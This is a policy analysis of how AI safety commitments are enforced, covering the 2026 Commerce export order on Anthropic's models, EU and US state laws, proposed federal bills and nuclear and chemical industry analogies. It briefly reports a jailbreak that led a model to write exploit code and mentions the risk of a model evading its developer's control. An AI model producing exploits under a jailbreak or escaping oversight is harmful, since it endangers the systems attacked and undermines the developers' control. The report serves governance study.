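Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that he gave no details. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecom company.

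The jailbreak seems to have been minor. It got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including several much weaker ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

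Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the department, was responsible for such assessments. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the order and found both sets "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department shut down a model whose protections its own experts rated highly.

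### Had Anthropic broken a promise?

The order did not enforce any voluntary commitment. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others, and had told officials several times about the planned release. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had not objected. Another told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

A source familiar with the government's thinking made a different complaint to Axios, that Anthropic showed a "lack of seriousness" about the jailbreak. According to the source, the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. This complaint concerns how Anthropic responded to a new finding, and none of the company's public pledges required it to withdraw a model whenever an official asked.

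A company that had kept all its promises could therefore have received the same order. Conversely, Commerce would have little reason to use export controls against a developer that skipped a promised audit but whose model posed no obvious threat to national security.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security, Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a rule in the export regulations,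 allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

The second provision concerns specific countries, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. A larger difficulty is that someone who uses Fable over the internet receives answers to prompts but never obtains the model's weights or code. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the current controls do not cover it.

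Commerce's best argument may be that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on a huge number of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough to make access an export. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Being able to extract a model's abilities from its answers looks much the same.

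An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. Anthropic also objected to the order but obeyed it within hours. A company threatened with criminal penalties cannot easily keep selling a product while a court decides whether the order is legal, so an order can be effective for several weeks even if its legal basis is doubtful.

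### The terms on which Anthropic's models returned

On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos again. He kept the right to change the list of institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

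Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. In the letter's final paragraph, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Commerce keeps the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

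The letter lets Commerce reimpose controls on Anthropic. This is a step-in rule, which none of the three government-brokered pledges contains. The penalty is serious, since Anthropic had just lost 18 days of sales from its best public model. But the rule lacks most of what lenders would insist on. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Commerce alone would decide whether Anthropic had been "proactive" enough, and it could also reimpose controls without finding a breach if circumstances changed.

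### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next release, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies.

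OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but Altman told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* adds that Lutnick phoned Altman and warned him not to proceed until more agencies agreed. Altman accepted the case for extensive testing, but wrote in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

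The administration had lifted the limits by 8 July. A White House official denied that the administration had cleared the release, telling Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". That was legally correct, and OpenAI could have refused the request. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen what happened when Anthropic turned down an informal demand. In the earlier deterrence formula, the order against Anthropic raised s, the chance that the government steps in, for every other developer too. The government got what it wanted from OpenAI without having to defend a legal theory in court.

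OpenAI had not breached a voluntary commitment either. Officials were still building a system for testing new models and wanted a say over this model before the system was ready.

### Voluntary testing before release

That system comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the action against Anthropic. Developers may offer the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing or approval of models. It also gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models are covered. Because the benchmarks would be classified, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a developer had withheld a covered model.

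Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI the following year. After the June episode, Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to assign its own engineers to work with the evaluators. It also committed to notifying officials quickly of serious jailbreaks and providing computing power for government research.

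These arrangements help the government detect problems, but an evaluator who finds one cannot stop the release. Passing a test does not protect the company either, as Anthropic learned three days after releasing Fable, so a developer might reasonably question what it gains by volunteering.

Kessler told Congress that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that skip the order's voluntary process, and that companies now know this, according to S&P Global. This gives developers a reason to take part, but not necessarily to be frank. CAISI and Kessler's bureau are both part of the Commerce Department, so a weakness that a company reveals in a voluntary test could become grounds for an export order. Companies would probably disclose more if Commerce guaranteed them time to fix such a weakness before issuing an order.

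### When a safety promise becomes a deceptive claim

The FTC's power is more closely tied to promises. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is "material", meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

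The FTC's ability to act therefore depends heavily on how a safety promise is worded. If a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release but has released one without such a test, the claim is false and easy to check. If it says only that it "aims" to test thoroughly, the FTC would struggle to show that anyone was misled. A release clause further protects the company, because it told customers in advance that it might lower its safeguards. A company can also announce that it is dropping a promise before it stops keeping it.

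Materiality is another obstacle. A bank choosing a model would care whether the developer protects customers' data, but it is less clear that a subscriber would choose a chatbot because its developer had promised to delay a future model that could help make a weapon. The law on deception focuses on buyers, who may care little about the promises that matter most to the public.

For a first violation, the FTC usually orders the company to stop rather than fining it, and the order often lasts 20 years. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of recovering consumers' money directly through the courts. A company that violates an order faces serious penalties. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 over claims that it had misled users about privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaching that order.

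The Facebook case shows how a company's voluntary promise can become a legal duty, with a heavy penalty for breaking it. FTC privacy orders often require regular outside assessments, so an order against an AI developer that had falsely claimed to carry out audits could make those audits compulsory. However, seven years passed between Facebook's order and its fine. A penalty that distant would do little to deter a developer that expected to gain $1 billion from a single early release.

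An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was conducting an industry-wide probe that included Anthropic and OpenAI. A probe does not establish a violation, and the FTC would have to bring a complaint or negotiate a settlement before it could impose any duties. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, which Crowell & Moring describe as partly responsible for keeping the United States ahead in AI. He may find it awkward to pursue the companies that lead depends on.

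### Why companies accept enforceable terms from CFIUS

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) shows how a government can obtain much firmer promises. The committee can recommend that the president block a foreign investor from buying a sensitive American business, which gives the parties a good reason to negotiate. They might agree to keep data in the United States, appoint a government-approved security officer, or pay for an outside monitor. A former CFIUS negotiator writing in Homeland Security News Wire recalls that the team spent long hours working out such duties with companies.

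The committee can also penalize a breach after the deal closes. In 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, which had signed an agreement as part of its merger with Sprint. The company had failed to prevent unauthorized access to some sensitive data and had not reported some incidents promptly.

The table compares a typical agreement of this kind with Lutnick's letter of 30 June.

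| | CFIUS agreement | Commerce's letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the company wants | Permission for a deal | An end to the ban on its models |
| What it promises | Specific duties, often with an outside monitor | Three broad commitments |
| Who decides whether there was a breach | A committee of several departments | The Commerce Department |
| What follows a breach | A fine or, in serious cases, a new review of the deal | A new licence requirement |

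Commerce similarly obtained its commitments by withholding something the company wanted, but it had to impose a ban first to have something to withhold. CFIUS can set its terms before anything has gone wrong, when both sides have time to write them carefully.

An AI developer needs no such permission to release a model, and the June executive order expressly does not require it. CFIUS has a role only when a foreign investor is involved. The government could instead attach conditions to another benefit, such as contracts, access to public land for data centres, or export licences for chips. Those conditions would bind only developers that wanted the benefit enough to accept them.

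### The Defense Department's demands

The government can also use contracts to weaken a developer's safety conditions. The Pentagon awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in July 2025. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations collapsed in February 2026. President Trump banned federal agencies from using Claude, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting it.

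Anthropic sued on 9 March, according to the Miami Herald. Judge Rita Lin blocked the federal ban and called it "First Amendment retaliation", but an appeals court in Washington sided with the military in April, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (Gold, 2026) reported in late June that the case was still going.

Anthropic's limits were a voluntary safety condition, and the government punished the company for keeping them. A developer deciding whether to accept a step-in rule would have to consider that the official who enforces its promises might later demand that it abandon some of them.

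The Decoder suggests that this quarrel was one likely factor in the export order four months later. The administration also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute, and this is some evidence against that view. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after its models were in use. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this difference the quarrel explains, because Commerce acted by private letter and did not publish its reasoning.

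### Is "presidential regulation" worth its speed?

Legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call government by this kind of direct pressure "presidential regulation". They consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026).

The June episode supports all three criticisms. Commerce set the terms in letters that the public saw only because journalists obtained them. Kessler said that no review by other departments was required or took place. The policy changed quickly, from an executive order disclaiming licences on 2 June, to a licence requirement on 12 June, to an accord based on "self-policing" in September. Secrecy is the least unusual of the three faults, since CFIUS agreements are usually confidential too, though those agreements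 rest on a statute that sets out the committee's powers.

The main defence of direct action is its speed. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, said the department had dealt with its concerns about Anthropic "in just two weeks". The shutdown itself came only a day after Amazon's warning. An agency writing a rule normally has to publish a draft and consider comments, which takes months. If the jailbreak had let anyone attack a power grid, even a response within a day might have been barely fast enough.

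But that speed also had drawbacks. Because the order took effect at once, Anthropic had no time to separate foreign users from American ones, and organisations that used Mythos to defend their networks lost access to it along with everyone else. A longer investigation might also have found that weaker models could do the same thing.

The need for speed justifies acting before a hearing, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had no right to one in the following 18 days. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. Under the current arrangement, a developer's position depends heavily on its relations with a few officials. In September, Lutnick said the administration now trusted the company, telling Axios, "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

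## What changes when a law stands behind the commitment?

Lutnick's June letter did not tell Anthropic which conduct would bring back the licence requirement. A statute can set out a company's duties, the penalty for breaching them and the route of appeal before any dispute with officials arises. The European Union and three American states have passed such laws for developers of advanced models, and all of them leave developers some choice. In the EU, a developer may sign a code of practice or comply another way. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer writes its own safety policy, and the law requires it to publish that policy and holds it accountable for departing from it.

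### The EU's optional code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to prepare technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm, its developer must also test it for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. An open licence does not exempt the developer of such a model, as Arab48 explains.

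These duties began on 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have a longer transition period, so a company may owe different duties for two of its models.

The duties are broad, so a developer may not know how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote after consulting companies and others, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, but signing it does not exempt them from the law.

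Article 56(9) of the Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, set common rules itself if a code is not ready or not adequate. Companies that disliked the drafts therefore had less to gain from stalling the code. This step-in rule applies when the whole drafting process fails, not when one company commits a breach.

The law also changed the bargaining between companies and regulators described earlier. Because the AI Act had already passed, companies that blocked the code would probably have faced rules they had less influence over. The experts published the code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the Act's duties began.

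### Signing, signing in part and refusing

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories. In July 2025, xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter, and Meta said it would not sign at all. All of these companies have the same duties under the Act for the same kind of model, but they differ in how they can show that they have met them.

A company that signed can point to the relevant chapter, so any dispute with the Commission is about whether it followed a text both sides know. A company that signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did, can do this for safety but needs another way to show that it meets the duties on copyright and transparency. A company that refused to sign has to design its own approach in all three areas and persuade the Commission that it is good enough. It can skip measures it considers wasteful, but it faces more legal work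 and more doubt about the result.

The Commission may use the code to judge even a company that refused to sign it. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, expects developers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the office.

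Refusing to sign a code backed by law achieves much less than refusing a purely voluntary pledge. Microsoft, for example, did not sign the White House accord and has no duties under it. Release clauses also have much less effect when a law backs the code. If a developer abandoned the code because a rival was ignoring it, the Act would still apply to both.

### How the Commission has used its powers

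The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The limit is the higher of the two figures, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Under Article 101, the Commission must consider commitments made in a code when it sets a fine, which may help a signatory that made an honest mistake.

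The maximum fine for the hypothetical developer in the earlier examples is $1.8 billion, which was too small to deter a breach. Losing access to the European market could cost the developer more, although it would keep its customers elsewhere.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than thirty companies had received requests, but it did not name them.

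Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked about security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than thirty companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If this account is right, companies that had ignored the informal process were among the first to face the formal one, much as in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid.

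A request must set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The researchers who scored the 2023 White House commitments had no such power.

When a journalist asked the Commission on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 11 October the Commission was reviewing companies' replies to its requests, according to Arab48, and could draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. A request does not establish a breach, and the Commission had not yet shown whether it would use its harsher powers against a leading developer.

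### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who expose problems, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes in a summary of the state laws that Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

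*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same four duties in every bill it covers. A developer must adopt a safety framework, publish it (perhaps with parts removed), assess its models' risks and reduce them. Most frontier developers had already promised roughly this in Seoul, but in California a company that never published a framework would be breaking the law.

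The state laws are weaker on outside checks. California's SB 53 was amended in July 2025 to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but the final text omits that requirement. New York's bill began with a similar requirement, which was dropped after fierce opposition. In both states, a developer now only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept its audit requirement.

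None of the three laws requires a "kill switch", the ability to shut a model down completely. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, did, and the requirement was among its most controversial parts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals have failed while those close to existing industry practice have passed. The California, New York and Illinois laws give transparency commitments legal backing but include no rule for stepping in when a model is dangerous.

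### Why a company might promise less

A law that holds a company to its own policy makes an ambitious policy riskier to write. Suppose a developer usually tests its models for 30 days, but commercial pressure leads it to cut the tests short in 20% of releases. It will breach its policy in all of those releases if it promises 30 days of testing, but perhaps in only 2% of releases if it promises 10. Promising the shorter period therefore cuts its expected breaches by 90%, even though it tests no model for longer.

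Vague wording protects a company even more, so a lawyer trying to avoid penalties will prefer a promise to test "as appropriate". A company might also keep two documents, a modest framework for the state and a more ambitious policy for the public. Departing from the public policy would not break the state law, although a false claim about it could still draw scrutiny from the Federal Trade Commission.

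The state laws limit this retreat by requiring a framework to cover certain subjects, including how the company will prevent critical incidents and intervene quickly when a risk becomes unacceptable. These requirements rule out an empty document but still allow a weak one. Publication also helps a little, because customers and journalists can compare a developer's new framework with its last one or with a rival's.

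Duties that do not depend on the company's promises are harder to avoid. New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, whatever their frameworks contain. California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is. California's whistleblower protections make it easier for staff to reveal an incident that the company has hidden. The RAISE Act has no such protections, according to CSIS, so New York may rely more on companies reporting honestly.

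Illinois's audits should expose a developer that ignores its own framework. But Tam describes them as compliance audits, so a company with undemanding rules can pass them, as it can the audits in the White House accord. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also have licensed reviewers assess the "adequacy" of very large developers' frameworks (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026).

In the EU, a developer gains less by promising little, because the Commission can assess a model and demand that the developer reduce the model's risks. But this leaves much to the Commission's judgement, and companies may not know in advance what it will accept.

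### The bill that the Senate blocked

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) explains that he used a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected.

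The bill would have created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release, compared with a voluntary period of up to 30 days under President Trump's June executive order. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

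Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He wanted a role for "independent judges" and said that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. His worry about Commerce was reasonable, given how the department had treated Anthropic in June. But blocking the bill left the department with the same export-control powers and no new statute to limit them.

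Warner had earlier proposed a milder measure, the Secure AI Act. Developers could no longer refuse to give the government access to their models for testing, but they would not need approval to release a model or have to fix what the tests found. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime.

Senators from both parties had also been negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their mid-September draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled two weeks later, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican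 leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

### Two proposals for stopping a dangerous model

The FRONTIER Act is the main bill in the House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two committees the same day. It would let a cabinet secretary issue an emergency order when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.

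Under the bill, the developer could ask for a fast hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court, according to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). Anthropic had neither right under Lutnick's letter. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit on officials might not have prevented the June order, because Lutnick cited a different ground.

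Ignoring an emergency order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day. If prosecutors could prove only one violation a day, the maximum fine would take 100 days to cancel out a $1 billion gain. The bill's criminal penalties are probably a stronger deterrent, because a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk.

Anthropic has offered US lawmakers its own draft AI safety bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other part of the government could suspend it. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack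 or the model evading its developer's control.

Having a judge decide should make it harder for officials to invent a danger because they dislike a company. A court ruling would also take longer than a phone call from Lutnick, and the judge would need technical evidence that Commerce might not have. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic would be subject to the law, so it would benefit from a high threshold.

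Under both proposals, the power to stop a model depends on imminent danger. If a developer skipped a promised test and its model seemed harmless, neither power would apply. But other violations of the FRONTIER Act carry a separate penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The table compares the laws in force or about to take effect with the two proposals.

| Regime | Trigger | Who decides | Sanction | Earliest date of use |
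|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breach of the Act's duties, whether or not the company signed the code | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall of the model | 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Failure to publish or follow a safety framework, or to report a critical incident | State authorities and courts | Liability under state law | January 2026 |
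| New York RAISE Act | Similar failures, with 72 hours to report an incident | State authorities and courts | Liability under state law | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Failure to have an annual independent audit | State authorities and courts | Liability under state law | 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (emergency orders) | Imminent catastrophic risk | A cabinet secretary, subject to a hearing and court review | Restriction of the model; up to $10 million per violation per day for defiance | Not yet law |
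| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk above a set level of harm | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Suspension of the model | Not yet law |

### Would a federal law override the states?

Congress can override state laws on a subject (preemption), so a federal law could remove the existing backstops as well as add a new one. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the state laws described above.

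Technology companies want a single set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that inconsistent state requirements are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

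That count includes AI bills of every kind. The laws on frontier models are few, apply mainly to large developers, and overlap heavily, so the cost argument is weaker for them than for AI law in general. A developer that met the strictest version of each rule would probably comply everywhere, though it would have to undergo an audit in Illinois and meet a 72-hour deadline in New York.

Opponents of preemption worry that a federal law would keep rules fixed while the technology changes. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan circulated an earlier draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, said of such a provision, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

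Fiefia had seen how the federal government could stop a state law without preempting it. His bill, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, had cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

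The administration has had less success against laws already in force. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of them. Neither measure is a statute, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that the president and the commission have no authority to override state law by themselves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A group of six senators led by Brian Schatz has introduced a bill to repeal the executive order, according to his office.

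The November 2026 elections changed the prospects for federal preemption of state laws. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws less strict than its own rules, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants a federal law to be mainly a "floor" of this kind, although the draft Anthropic showed lawmakers in October would have overridden some state laws.

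Democrats cannot pass such a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so either President Trump would have to sign the bill or many Republicans would have to vote to override his veto.

A floor could also be hard to apply. Suppose Congress required a review every two years of whether a developer's framework was adequate, while Illinois required an annual audit of whether the developer had followed it. The Illinois audit would be more frequent, but the federal reviewers would have a harder question to answer. A developer that wanted to avoid the annual audit could argue in court that the Illinois law was less protective than the federal one.

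## Have step-in threats worked in other industries?

Most of the laws behind AI safety commitments are too recent to have much of an enforcement record, but other industries have used similar arrangements for decades. In four of the five cases below, a public authority could act if companies did not keep their promises. The fifth, the American chemical industry's safety programme, had no working penalty and serves as a contrast. It is often hard to tell whether a threat changed anything, because companies also improve for other reasons, such as better technology or expensive fuel.

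### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor, so each utility had a stake in how the others ran their plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of the industry's reform, Rees considers its self-regulation a surprising success.

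INPO sends teams, which can include staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant and report their findings to the utility's chief executive. In the 1980s, INPO also graded each plant, with 5 as the lowest grade. INPO cannot fine a utility or close a reactor, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can do both. INPO may share its findings with the NRC. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that it has done so twice, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

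At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's private pressure failed for more than two years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a January 1988 letter to the board of the plant's operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company. One of the company's top executives forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of decline at the plant and told the company's two most senior executives. A year later they returned earlier than usual and put the plant in the lowest category. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", wrote again because managers had been defensive, and met the two executives privately. By October 1986 the plant had moved up one category.

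The NRC had its own concerns, and its chairman also met the chief executive privately that autumn. But the decisive information came from six General Electric engineers working at the plant, whom the company had hired in late 1986 to help make its control-room staff more professional. They told managers about the operators' conduct, without success, and then told the NRC.

NRC officials told Congress they had confirmed in March 1987 that operators at a Philadelphia Electric Company nuclear plant slept on duty and that their supervisors knew (NRC, 1988). On 31 March, the agency ordered both of the plant's reactors to shut down. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely. That standard for intervening is much easier to meet than the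 FRONTIER Act's, which would require an imminent catastrophe for an emergency order against an AI model.

The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That included its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed. The lost operating time therefore hurt the company far more than the fine.

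INPO had detected the problem early but had taken it to the executives responsible for it. According to Pate, INPO first briefed a board committee in August 1987, five months after the shutdown. In January 1988, INPO asked the company to send Pate's letter to the plant's co-owners, its insurer and the NRC. The insurer had arranged in 1984 to receive INPO's evaluations, but Pate's chronology mentions no action by the insurer before the shutdown.

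Even the shutdown did not quickly change the company's management. When INPO put the plant back in the lowest category in September 1987, the chief executive asked INPO's team why it was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganized. The company also refused at first to let INPO read its internal investigation. In his covering letter, Austin wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility and was looking outside the company for someone to lead its nuclear work.

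Other utilities could not be sure that the NRC would treat them the same way. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the NRC had shut down five operating plants over 25 years. GAO thought these decisions looked inconsistent, because the NRC had let other plants with similar problems keep running.

It is hard to say how much of the industry's improvement came from INPO. Rees conducted more than a hundred interviews, which are good evidence of how utilities put pressure on one another. But every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so he had no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also supervised all of them, and after Three Mile Island the utilities had strong reasons of their own to become more careful.

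### Chemical companies without a penalty

The chemical industry had a similar reputation problem. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, created the Responsible Care programme.

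Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

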